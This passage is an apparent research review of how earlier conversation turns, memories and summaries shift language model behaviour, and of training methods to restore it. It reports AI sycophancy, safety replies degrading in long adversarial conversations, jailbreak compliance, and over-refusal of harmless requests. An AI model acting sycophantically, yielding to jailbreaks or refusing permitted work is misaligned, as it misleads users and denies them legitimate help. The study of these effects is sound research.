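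Telling the model plainly that the draft was wrong did not restore its original accuracy on most benchmarks. Finding the error itself did not always help the model either. GPT-OSS-20B solved only 28.5% of the 2024 problems in the runs where it had correctly marked the draft as incorrect. Those runs may have involved a different mix of problems, so the comparison with 51.9% is approximate. Some other models recovered almost completely once they spotted the error.

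In the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, models that had seen a wrong attempt kept part of its structure in their new solutions. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree showing which numbers are combined first, and their trees resembled the wrong attempt's tree more closely than those from attempts made without seeing one. This may also explain why a user's retraction had so little effect in Shnaidman's experiments, since the text of a wrong answer can continue to affect what a model writes next even when the model treats the answer as wrong.

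Filtering the draft worked better than labelling the error. When GPT-OSS-20B first reduced the draft to the steps it classified as correct and useful, its accuracy on one set of competition problems rose from 20.5% to 45.8%, still below the 58.6% it scored without a draft.

Longer reasoning may remove the effect in simpler tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the share of mistakes in a model's earlier turns on long, multi-step tasks. More past mistakes led to more new ones, even in larger models. However, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models in *Contextual Drag* also reasoned at length, so the different results probably come from the tasks. A model can redo a simple step from scratch, but on a hard problem it has to find an approach and may take one from a wrong draft.

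*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) inserted a wrong answer into the assistant's earlier turns one to five times, with no correction from the user. Increasing the repetitions from one to five lowered performance by at least another 14%. This decline with repetition resembles the many-shot effect, although here the repeated example is a particular answer rather than a way of behaving.

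### From task success to dispositions

Most of these experiments measure whether the model completes a task correctly, so they provide little direct evidence about whether it has become more agreeable or more inclined to refuse. In many of the conversations, the user also works on the same problem from beginning to end, so there is no detour.

The results probably carry over best to specific claims. If a chatbot has written three times that toads and frogs are different species, those sentences resemble the wrong drafts in Cheng's experiment, and the model can reuse them when the user asks again. Dutta and colleagues likewise found that a model's own false answer adds to the effect of the user's pressure. Nam and colleagues found something similar for opinions. They asked models to take a side on 56 controversial claims, including one about whether employers should be allowed to track their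 staff, and the models sometimes abandoned their usual side to match a view that the user or the assistant had expressed earlier.

A general tendency to agree with the user is different, because it gives the model no particular sentence to copy. Liu and colleagues planted reckless advice in the assistant's turns, and it rarely affected the answer to an unrelated question. By analogy, a chatbot that gave in to a user's false claim about toads might repeat that claim without becoming more likely to give in about tax.

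In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after different kinds of ordinary earlier context. They wrote 3,298 messages that invite a model to endorse something it ought to question, each suited to a particular invented user. They sent these messages to 14 models after the different contexts and counted how often the models agreed when they should have corrected or qualified the claim.

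Long analytical text with no personal content slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. Conversations that revealed a user's personality increased it, even when the message that followed came from a different invented user. The largest increase, 6.97 percentage points, came from a profile of the user who wrote the message, placed directly before it. A chat about the user's life may therefore make a chatbot more agreeable, even if a long digression about algebra does not.

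Jain and colleagues distinguish ordinary agreement from *perspective sycophancy*, in which a model's answers reflect the user's political outlook. Perspective sycophancy increased only when the model could correctly infer the user's views from the context, so a digression must reveal those views to have this effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used fixed conversation histories that the tested models had not written, and did not vary the assistant's replies separately from the user's messages. Their result therefore can't show whether a model becomes more agreeable because it has learned about the user or because the earlier replies were warm and accommodating. Replaying the same personal conversations with neutral replies, as Li and colleagues did for practical tasks, would help separate these explanations.

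## How long a shift lasts, within a conversation and beyond it

Most of the experiments described so far measured a shift once, soon after the detour, so they don't show whether it wears off as the conversation continues. The shift should fade if old text loses influence as new text piles up, but it should last if earlier turns act as evidence about the speaker, because neutral turns add no new evidence.

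### Attention decay

The best-known evidence for fading comes from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Li and colleagues who replaced earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The researchers had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One might have to answer in French while the other had to be full of joy. To test the French speaker in the fifth round, the researchers replaced its partner's fifth message with a fixed question, and a short program measured how French the answer was. They wrote 100 system prompts of this kind and averaged the scores over 200 conversations.

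Llama 2 70B, a chat model from Meta, followed its own instruction less and less over the eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, even though it received only the partner's messages and not the instruction itself. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by 10%. The researchers call this *instruction drift*.

They suspected that the cause was *attention decay*. To produce each token, a model weighs all the earlier tokens, and in each attention head the weights add up to 1. If the model spread this weight evenly, the share going to a 100-token system prompt would fall smoothly, from 10% in a text of 1,000 tokens to 2.5% in a text of 4,000. The researchers measured the prompt's actual share in a smaller Llama 2 model. It stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

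One explanation for these steps is geometric. A network represents each token as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the arrows for the system prompt form a narrow cone. In a simplified network, the arrow for each word the model writes is a weighted mix of earlier arrows, so it stays in or near the cone. The user's words can point in other directions, which widens the cone and makes the system prompt's directions a smaller part of it.

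The argument leaves out some components of a real network, and one of its main results requires far more text than the experiment contained. That result is that random user tokens will almost certainly widen the cone to fill the whole space if there are at least four times as many tokens as dimensions. For Llama 2 70B, that means more than 32,000 tokens, but its context window held only 4,096.

The proposed remedy, *split-softmax*, increases the model's attention to the system prompt. It changes the prompt's share of attention from π to π^*k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total is still 1. With *k* at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its instructions better but lost some accuracy on a general knowledge test. Early in the conversation, split-softmax worked better than repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, but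 late in the conversation it worked less well.

Li and colleagues present attention decay as a hypothesis about the cause of drift, since they had shown only that the two occur together. The success of split-softmax doesn't prove the hypothesis, because extra attention might strengthen an instruction regardless of what had weakened it.

Fading would weaken the influence of the detour, but also that of the system prompt, which is usually the oldest text in the context. A chatbot deployed as a strict tutor might lose much of its tutor persona along with the effects of the detour, and end up closer to its default persona than to its behaviour at the start of the conversation.

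### An instruction given only once

*DIAL* (2026), a paper on controlling how strongly a model follows an instruction, reports a more recent measurement. The researchers told Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to express a concept, such as a Shakespearean style. They then made ten requests in one conversation, and judge models scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept.

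When only the first message contained the instruction, the score was 1.44 for the first reply, 0.64 for the second and 0.20 for the tenth. The score without any instruction was 0.16, so the instruction's effect had almost disappeared by the tenth reply. When every message repeated the instruction, the tenth reply still scored 1.27.

The paper attributes the loss to attention decay. But if the score without an instruction is about 0.16 throughout, more than 60% of the effect disappeared between the first reply and the second, when the instruction was only one exchange old. Gradual dilution would hardly work that fast. The evidence account doesn't predict such a drop either, because by then the context contained a reply that followed the instruction. Perhaps the model took the instruction to apply only to the first request, since both were in the same message.

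Another result in the paper suggests that weaker attention to the instruction explains only part of the decline. The researchers' own method pushes the network's activations towards the concept at every word, so the model doesn't need to find the instruction in its context. The score still fell, from 1.55 to 1.13 at the second turn and 0.69 at the tenth. The researchers had trained the method only on single requests. When they added unrelated earlier turns to half of the training examples, most of the decline disappeared.

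### Fading or evidence?

Several earlier results fit the evidence account better than the idea that shifts fade. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, models gave fewer correct answers when five neutral exchanges came between the argument and a reworded question, although the new wording may have caused this. A passage from a vacuum cleaner manual barely lowered GPT-4's anxiety score. In the experiments that replaced single replies with "Acknowledged", a reply's distance from the final question made almost no difference to its effect.

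Other results suggest that shifts fade. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters weakened even in interviews that consisted of in-character answers. Kwok and colleagues found that the effect of painful disclosures shrank over four superficial turns but didn't disappear. The persistence rates from Simhi and colleagues can't be used to test whether shifts fade, because their method assumes that they do.

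A turn may be neutral for one disposition but not for another, which would explain many of these results. When a model is supposed to write like Shakespeare, every later reply in plain English is an example of the opposite behaviour, so the instruction has less effect with each new request. A conversation about garden ponds may contain nothing that contradicts a false claim about toads. If this explanation is right, a shift in style should wear off during ordinary conversation, while a mistaken fact could persist until the user asks about it again. It doesn't explain the interviews, where nearly all the examples pointed towards the character.

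Researchers could test directly whether a shift fades by putting the same detour in many copies of a conversation, adding 0, 5, 20 or 80 neutral turns with fixed replies, and then asking the original question. The remaining shift should shrink as the number of neutral turns grows if it fades, but stay the same if the chatbot's answer depends on a simple tally of the evidence in the conversation. No published experiment seems to have done this.

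### Does drift level off?

A shift could also grow as a conversation continues. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it usually levels off instead. They measured drift at each turn as the divergence between a model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a reliable example of keeping to the user's goal. (The measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.) They describe its course with the formula

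*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here *D*ₜ is the divergence at turn *t*, *g* is the model's systematic tendency to drift or recover, η is random noise and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. The *equilibrium* is the level at which the divergence stops changing on average. A model at equilibrium can still behave very differently from how it did at the start.

In one of the two test settings, an eight-turn writing task, the model had to rewrite a passage in exactly three bullet points, in a formal tone and within a word limit, while the user made increasingly strong requests that conflicted with these rules, such as adding a personal anecdote. In the other, the model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight. The divergence fluctuated in both settings but did not keep growing.

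To estimate the equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line, *a* + *bD*ₜ, to the change in divergence from one turn to the next. The slope *b* was negative for every model, which they interpret as a force that pulls the model back. But pure noise also produces a negative slope. If each turn's divergence is a fresh random draw around a fixed average, a lower value will usually follow a high one, the slope will be −1, and the line will account for half of the variation in the changes. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, the slope was −1.05 and the line accounted for 49% of the variation.

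With those figures, a divergence of 10 at one turn predicts 15.0 at the next, and a divergence of 20 predicts 14.5. The current level therefore has almost no bearing on the next one, so a bad turn did little to make the following turn worse. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message largely predicts a model's position. But the figures don't show that anything pulled the model back. The fits also appear to use only seven changes each, and the one for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders has a slope of −2.44, which would make the divergence swing more widely each turn instead of settling.

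The reminders restated the original goal at two fixed turns. In the customer task, they lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's rating of how well the replies fitted the goal by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. In the writing task, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model, although the paper describes the decline as consistent. In one example, the 8B model broke the word limit twice and obeyed it again right after a reminder. In some of the customer conversations, drift resumed after the reminders. The writing task did not test whether a model would return on its own, because the user kept making the conflicting requests.

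Eight turns is also very short compared with the conversations that worry developers. In August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. That estimate doesn't show how the models treat an ordinary request after such a conversation.

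### Two models with nobody to change the subject

If a conversation has a state that it tends to fall into and stay in, a shift towards that state could last indefinitely. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) looked for such states in 20-turn debates between chatbots. The study used seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano, and 20 topics, such as zoos and the death penalty. In some debates a model argued with a copy of itself, and in others with a different model.

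The researchers converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for its topic so that the result reflected the model's way of arguing more than the subject. When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations started close together and then moved apart, with each model moving towards its own region. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, often commented on the conversation itself. The models reached similar regions when neither copy had a side to defend, and when the researchers repeated some of the debates.

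The paper's main test of whether these regions are separate is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final replies. All the ratios were above 1, which Ko and Geiping take as a sign of separation. But the ratio can't be below 1, even for two identical sets of replies, because the average squared distance between two sets equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. The repeated runs are better evidence that the regions are real.

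It is less clear whether they are attractors. An attractor should make different conversations more alike over time, and three models' final replies did vary less across topics than their first replies. The final replies of the other four varied more, as did those of Claude Opus 4.5, which took part only in shorter debates with itself. "Characteristic style" may describe these models better than "attractor".

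The method also doesn't measure what share of conversations reached an attractor, because it defines each region by where the debates ended. Anthropic did report a frequency for a more dramatic case in 2025, according to Ko and Geiping. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words.

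The debates ran without interruption, so they can't show what would bring a model out of its region. Changing a model's partner is the nearest thing to an intervention, and where a conversation ends up depends partly on the partner. On a scale from 0 (the model ended in its own usual place) to 1 (it ended in its partner's), Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67.

The debates are limited evidence about ordinary chats because two models can amplify each other's habits without a human who gets bored, objects or asks for practical help. In the conversation that Lu and colleagues tracked, a few practical requests moved Qwen back towards its default persona. A user who encourages the shift at every turn acts more like the second chatbot, and conversations with such users probably carry the most risk of lasting drift.

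### When software summarises the conversation

Software can compact a long conversation before it reaches the model's reading limit. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a set-up that does this once the history reaches a set fraction of that limit. With a limit of 200,000 tokens and a fraction of 0.8, for example, compaction happens at 160,000 tokens. A shift can then outlast the original text only if the shorter version preserves something that causes it.

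The summary may also lose the instructions that defined the starting behaviour. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) placed 20 unusual project decisions, such as a client's veto of a particular database, in an 88-turn conversation. It then simulated a long working session, in which a model summarised the conversation, did more work and summarised the summary. After three rounds, 53% of the decisions had been lost. The model gave no sign of uncertainty and carried on with its defaults.

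Summaries seem to contradict a user's requirements much less often than they omit them. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), human reviewers identified 269 requirements that were still in force when software summarised a programming conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 compared these requirements with the summaries and found that the summaries contradicted only three.

Leaving something out of a summary can help, as when Shnaidman's neutral summary omitted the user's false claim. But if a summary drops the instruction to act as a tutor, the model will behave like a general assistant, and an observer who doesn't know about the instruction might mistake this for a healthy return to its original dispositions. A summary could also make the effects of a detour last longer, for example by recording the model's concession that toads aren't frogs as an agreed fact.

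### Notes that carry over into a new chat

Opening a new chat completely removes the effects of a detour only if the software carries nothing over. Many assistants now keep notes about the user and often insert them into the system prompt of every new conversation. Notes made during the detour can therefore affect the new chat, even though the old transcript is gone.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how stored memories about a user affect the answers of 18 models. Each model received between 4 and 16 memories about an invented user, followed by a question. Some questions tested for *leakage*, in which a memory from one part of life distorts an answer about another. Others tested for *sycophancy*, in which the user's stored beliefs affect an answer that should be objective. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best, with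 rates of 4% for leakage and 59% for sycophancy.

The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three replies was bad, so these rates don't estimate how often the problem occurs in daily use. As a control, they randomly swapped memories between users. The failure rate for leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its previous level, so the content of the memories was causing much of the distortion.

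The researchers also put 150 of the questions at the end of longer, unrelated conversations. The failure rates stayed close to those for a single question, which is evidence against simple fading. Many of the sycophancy rates were so close to 100% that some weakening might not have shown, but the leakage rates had plenty of room to fall.

Filtering the memories reduced the problem but also blocked useful ones. One filter passed on only the memories that resembled the question closely enough. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the required similarity from 0% to 60%, average leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But the models failed 97% of the questions that needed a memory, up from 20%. The nut allergy example raised the same difficulty. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether a model can ignore, restrict, update or use a memory as each case requires.

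*PersistBench* used prewritten memories, but in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the assistant decide what to save, which is a better test of how a detour affects a later chat. They ran 16 models in two personal-assistant programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In a first chat of five turns, the user made a questionable claim. The researchers then deleted the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new chat, so the claim could carry over only through notes the assistant had chosen to save.

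In one case, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and asked for a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The assistant saved this as a preference. In a new chat, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, but the assistant told the client to use it to catalogue every item.

Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs when the assistant had saved it in its notes, and in 35.6% when it had not. The 35.6% is the baseline, because a model may side with a claim like this without having heard it from the user. The difference of 32.5 percentage points may overstate the notes' effect, because the assistants chose which claims to save and may have saved the ones they were already inclined to accept.

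The results varied greatly between models and between the two programs.

| Model | Saved the claim, Hermes-Agent | Later answers relied on it, Hermes-Agent | Saved the claim, OpenClaw | Later answers relied on it, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.9% | 70.8% | 18.4% | 53.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 20.0% | 15.2% | 10.1% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 81.7% | 37.6% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.1% | 72.8% | 42.3% | 56.0% |
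| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 20.4% | 16.0% | 10.4% | 10.5% |

The newer models from OpenAI and DeepSeek saved fewer claims and relied on them much less. But in OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 relied on the claim in 53.5% of runs and saved it in only 18.4%, so saved notes can't account for most of its failures.

In 38.8% of runs, the saved note stated the claim with more authority than the user had, for example by turning a passing opinion into a settled preference. A new chat then starts from this firmer version, which stays in force until someone changes or deletes the note. Saved claims also raised the failure rate of later answers on different subjects by about 20 points.

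Mao and colleagues tested remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. Editing the stored note worked better than correcting the assistant in conversation. It lowered the failure rate on the same subject from 36.3% to 30.3% in Hermes-Agent and from 37.9% to 31.6% in OpenClaw. MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in less than a quarter of its runs, so if each saved note added the average 32.5 points, notes would have raised its overall failure rate by only seven or eight points. Editing removed about six of those points. A strong instruction not to save such claims lowered the failure rate to that of runs in which the assistant had saved nothing.

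## Training a model to come back

Deleting history, adding reminders and activation capping all act during a conversation, and someone has to apply them each time. Training changes the model's weights, so a model that had learned to return would do so without help. Several recent methods aim at something like this, but most of the tests measure how a model behaves during a disturbance, not after it.

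### What single exchanges leave untrained

When developers train a model on single exchanges, they have it imitate good replies to requests or reward the good replies it produces. This shapes the clean baseline directly, but it affects the probabilities after a detour only if what the model learned carries over. A model could answer every fresh question about toads correctly and still answer wrongly after an argument, and its training score would not reflect the wrong answers.

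A model can do much worse over several turns even without an argument. *MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, tool use, database queries and programming. The model got 79.3% of the tasks right when one message gave all the requirements, but only 52.8% when the same requirements arrived over several turns. (This is a different team from the Zheng and colleagues who studied explanations after refusals.)

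Part of the reason is that a conversation contains the model's own mistakes. A model trained only on clean requests has seen few examples of how to answer after making an error, much as a learner who has only watched good driving has never seen how to get a car out of a ditch.

Safety training may have the same weakness. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that the share of safe replies fell from nearly all at the start to about 45% by turn 11. In much longer conversations, the user's messages tended to become safer, but the model's replies kept getting less safe. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have recovered. But the paper cautions that a message that looks harmless can still serve a harmful aim by referring to earlier text, so this isn't a clean test of whether the model returns to its original dispositions.

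### Learning which instructions no longer apply

Suppose a user asks for a summary in bullet points, limits it to a hundred words, asks for the bullets to be removed, changes the subject, and then comes back to the summary. The model should still keep to the word limit and leave out the bullets. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) trained models on conversations like this one, half of which included a digression and a return to the task.

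The instructions all concern form, such as writing without commas or ending with a set phrase, so a program can check every reply. *Persistence* is the share of current instructions that a reply follows. *Relapse* is the share of withdrawn or replaced instructions that it still follows. A conversation counts as a *success* only if every reply follows all the current instructions and none of the withdrawn ones.

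Relapse comes close to measuring residue because Varshney and Yadav counted only instructions that the untrained model satisfied by chance in under 5% of its ordinary replies. If a model still writes without commas after the user lifts a ban on them, the ban is probably the reason.

The full method has three stages. In the first, the model practises following single instructions, summarising which instructions are in force and which the user has withdrawn, and replying when given a correct summary. In the second, it writes its own summaries and replies for new conversations and trains on those that pass every check. The third stage uses direct preference optimisation, mostly on pairs of replies in which the rejected reply follows a withdrawn instruction and the preferred one passes every check.

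The researchers also trained versions without parts of this recipe. The table shows results from their first run with Llama 3.1 8B, tested on 300 conversations that included some kinds of instruction absent from the training.

| Training | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| Single requests only | 84.7% | 16.4% |
| First stage | 84.1% | 25.4% |
| First stage, with withdrawn instructions left out of the summary | 88.2% | 27.6% |
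| First two stages, with no summaries | 87.8% | 27.7% |
| First two stages | 85.3% | 24.6% |
| First two stages, but answering without a summary | 82.5% | 24.6% |
| All three stages | 83.4% | 9.4% |

Training that stopped before the third stage made the model better at following instructions but worse at dropping them. Even training on single requests, where no instruction is withdrawn, slightly increased relapse.

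A second run, tested on 240 conversations with familiar kinds of instruction, gave the same result. Relapse was 0.092 without training, 0.264 after the first two stages and 0.074 after all three. Success rose from 0.321 to 0.379 and then to 0.475. (Success can rise along with relapse because it also depends on how often a model follows the current instructions.)

The model that relapsed so often could usually identify which instructions no longer applied. In the first run, after two stages of training, its summaries were exactly right on 92% of turns with familiar kinds of instruction. Varshney and Yadav conclude that tracking instructions and obeying them are separate skills. Their second stage discarded replies that followed withdrawn instructions, but it never showed the model that such replies were wrong. The third stage showed it this with 931 pairs and took 17 minutes of training.

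The rise may have another cause, because the researchers measured the chance rates only on the untrained model, and training could have changed them. Many of the relapses involved writing without commas or digits, or using a set number of sentences or paragraphs. A model that had learned to write shorter, plainer replies might do some of these things without being told. Measuring each trained model's replies in conversations that never contained the instruction would show whether this explains the rise.

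The third stage clearly improves on the first two alone, but its advantage over no training is less certain. On unfamiliar instructions in the second run, relapse fell from 12.4% to 9.7%, which could be due to chance. The drop was clearer with Qwen2.5-7B, from 23.0% to 14.4%.

An untrained Llama model relapsed more often when software listed the withdrawn instructions before every message. The list was accurate and its heading said not to follow them, but relapse rose from 13.0% to 38.0%. Shnaidman found something similar when a context mentioned a wrong answer and rejected it.

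The training also lowered Llama's score on a standard test of single instructions from 72.5% to 66.0%. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones recovered most of that loss, but relapse went back up to 15.2%.

Of the methods in this section, StateWise comes closest to testing whether a model returns to its original dispositions, because it measures behaviour after the user has withdrawn an instruction. But it doesn't score the turns after a digression separately, and going back to normal after a ban on commas ends is very different from doing so after an argument or a role ends.

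### Answering as if the context were clean

*Consistency training* teaches a model to give the same answer with and without irrelevant text in the prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) does this with pairs of prompts. For the toad question, the clean prompt would be "Are toads frogs?" and the wrapped prompt "I'm fairly sure they're different species, but what do you think? Are toads frogs?" The model answers the clean prompt and is then trained to give that same answer to the wrapped one, so nobody has to write the target answer.

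This version trains on the words of the answer. Another trains on the activations, by minimising

average over layers and positions of ‖*h*(wrapped) − *h*(clean)‖²

Here *h*(wrapped) is the activation that the model being trained computes for a word in the wrapped prompt, and *h*(clean) is the original model's activation for the same word in the clean prompt. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, which in this example is the question.

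Irpan and colleagues tested whether models would still pick a wrong answer suggested by the user after training. Training on words raised the share of questions on which Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggested answer from 67.8% to 79.5%, and training on activations raised it to 80.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, rising from 86.0% to 89.2% with training on words and to 86.7% with training on activations. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed little.

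The effect on jailbreaks was much larger, but so were the side effects. On one set of disguised harmful requests, training on words cut Gemini's rate of harmful compliance from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share it answered of 105 harmless requests written to resemble jailbreaks also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. Training on activations changed both rates less, to 52.2% and 95.2% respectively. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training would reduce the unnecessary refusals, but they also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much.

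All of these tests put the misleading text in the same prompt as the request, so they measure resistance. But the method could easily be adapted to train a model to return. The wrapped prompt would contain the whole argument about toads, the user's retraction and the final question, and the clean prompt would contain only the question. Training on such pairs would reduce the residue directly.

Consistency training would not improve the baseline, however. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to models that they had deliberately given bad habits. In models that already tended to agree with users, the training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. The two methods that Irpan and colleagues used raised sycophancy by 10.0 and 18.8 percentage points on average, although both reduced emergent misalignment in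 95% of runs.

Africa and Mani explain that these models' answers to the clean prompts were often sycophantic already, so the training spread the sycophancy instead of removing it. This is a little puzzling, because the clean prompt in their example asks for a greatest common divisor and states no opinion that the model could agree with. Perhaps the models had learned to open with praise whatever the question. The problem almost disappeared in Llama models that had already had ordinary assistant training. Their average change was −0.2 points, compared with +19.8 for the versions without it. Developers who use consistency training should therefore check the clean answers first.

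### Cleaned histories and single-turn anchors

The same idea can help with a model's own earlier replies. *MAIGO* trains a model using two copies of it. The first, called the student, works through a task whose requirements arrive a piece at a time, with all its earlier replies in the context. The second reads the same user messages with those replies removed. Training moves the student's next-word probabilities towards those of the second copy. For the final answer, the second copy also gets a restatement of the whole task, but not the solution.

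With this training, Qwen2.5-7B's average on tasks given in pieces rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, while its average on tasks given in one complete prompt fell from 79.3% to 78.6%. Llama 3.1 8B improved by about as much on tasks given in pieces and gained slightly on complete prompts.

Deleting the untrained Qwen model's earlier replies before its final answer also raised its accuracy on tool tasks, from 16.8% to 54.5%. The trained model reached 46.8% with its replies still in place. Training did better on the other three kinds of task, although the two experiments scored answers slightly differently. The trained model also keeps its old replies, which it needs to answer some follow-up requests.

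Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They picked mathematics problems that a model solved more reliably from a single prompt than at the end of a conversation. Each final answer then earned the reward

*R* = *V* + *S*/*G*

*V* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *G* is the number of answers the model tries. *S*, the *single-turn anchor*, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model gives to each word of the new answer after reading all the correct information in one prompt. When the model tries eight answers, the anchor can add at most 0.125, so a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

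The training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on mathematics from 63.8% to 85.7% when information arrived in pieces. Accuracy on programming, which was not in the training, rose from 31.2% to 35.0%. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers measured a small drop in accuracy on mathematics problems given in a single prompt, from 78.2% to 75.4%.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether their models had just stopped using their earlier replies. Before training, the final answer usually followed the same reasoning as the previous reply, whether that reply was useful or misleading. After training, it still did so when the previous reply was useful, but less often when it was misleading.

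Neither method was tested on a detour, because the user worked on one problem throughout. The tests show recovery only from the model's own premature answers, in tasks with a checkable result. Zheng and colleagues say their results don't establish anything about refusal or safety in open conversation. They add that a model better at keeping to a task over many turns might also keep to a harmful one.

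### Rewarding a steady character

Reinforcement learning can also score every turn of a conversation. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to models that play human users, for example to test a tutoring program. Such models tend to slip out of their roles. A simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a few kind words from the therapist, and a simulated student may switch to whichever way of learning the teacher finds easiest.

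The researchers measured consistency in three ways, by comparing each line with the character description, with the character's earlier lines, and with answers to questions about the character's beliefs. They used the first measure as the reward. A judge model gave each new line 1 if it fitted the description and 0 if it didn't.

The training data came from about 39,000 lines of simulated dialogue. Compared with untrained Llama 3.1 8B, the trained model's consistency score was 58.5% higher in casual conversation, 37.6% higher for patients and 20.6% higher for students. The score stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns. Imitating good examples helped less, as did a simpler method that learns from a fixed set of judged replies.

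This tests resistance, because the other speaker keeps talking to the character and nobody ends the role. The training would suit a tutor who must not drift into giving away the answers. It might do harm where a role is supposed to end, because it never rewards stepping out of the role. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that their method may penalise justified changes. For example, a simulated patient whom no therapy could help would be consistent, but a therapist program that practised on such patients would learn little about when therapy works.

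### Practice at recovering from a bad start

Another approach is to start the model off badly on purpose and reward it for recovering. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, applied this to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They first measured how easily a bad start misleads such a model. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 gave safe answers to 72.2% of harmful requests. When it had to continue from the first 200 words of a much weaker model's reasoning, the figure fell to 35.1%.

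In training, the researchers started some of the model's reasoning with text written by another model. This text led towards helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The model wrote the rest, and its reward depended only on the final answer, so it had to abandon the line of thought it had been given to earn a high reward. It received no credit or blame for the planted words.

Peng and colleagues compared this with the same reinforcement learning without the planted text. With the planted text, scores were 12.3% higher on plainly harmful requests and 21.0% higher on jailbreaks. Helpfulness on harmless requests that models tend to refuse was also 7.8% higher, and mathematical ability did not decline. Two earlier methods that trained only on safety data made models safer but less helpful. The models trained with the planted text also stayed safe when the researchers repeatedly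 restarted their reasoning from a bad point.

All of this recovery happens within one reply. The model learns to correct bad reasoning before the user sees an answer. This training may or may not help it recover from a bad answer it gave three turns earlier.

Recovery between turns is harder to score. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) proposes a measure for it, and looks for the first safe reply after an unsafe one in 597 conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. But that reply may be safe only because the request was easier, so a fair score would need a paired comparison.

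### Ignoring the past and accepting corrections

Training a model to return could teach it to disregard what users told it earlier, including valid corrections. Chen and colleagues have the most direct evidence of this risk. In one of their tests, the user states a mathematics problem with some wrong figures, then corrects them one at a time. The table shows how often each model reached the right answer after different kinds of training on mathematical conversations.

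| Model | Untrained | Imitating correct answers | Preference pairs | Rewarding correct answers | Reward with single-turn anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9% | 69.4% | 52.2% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.4% | 80.9% | 80.1% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.5% | 51.9% | 36.8% | 62.0% | 64.0% |

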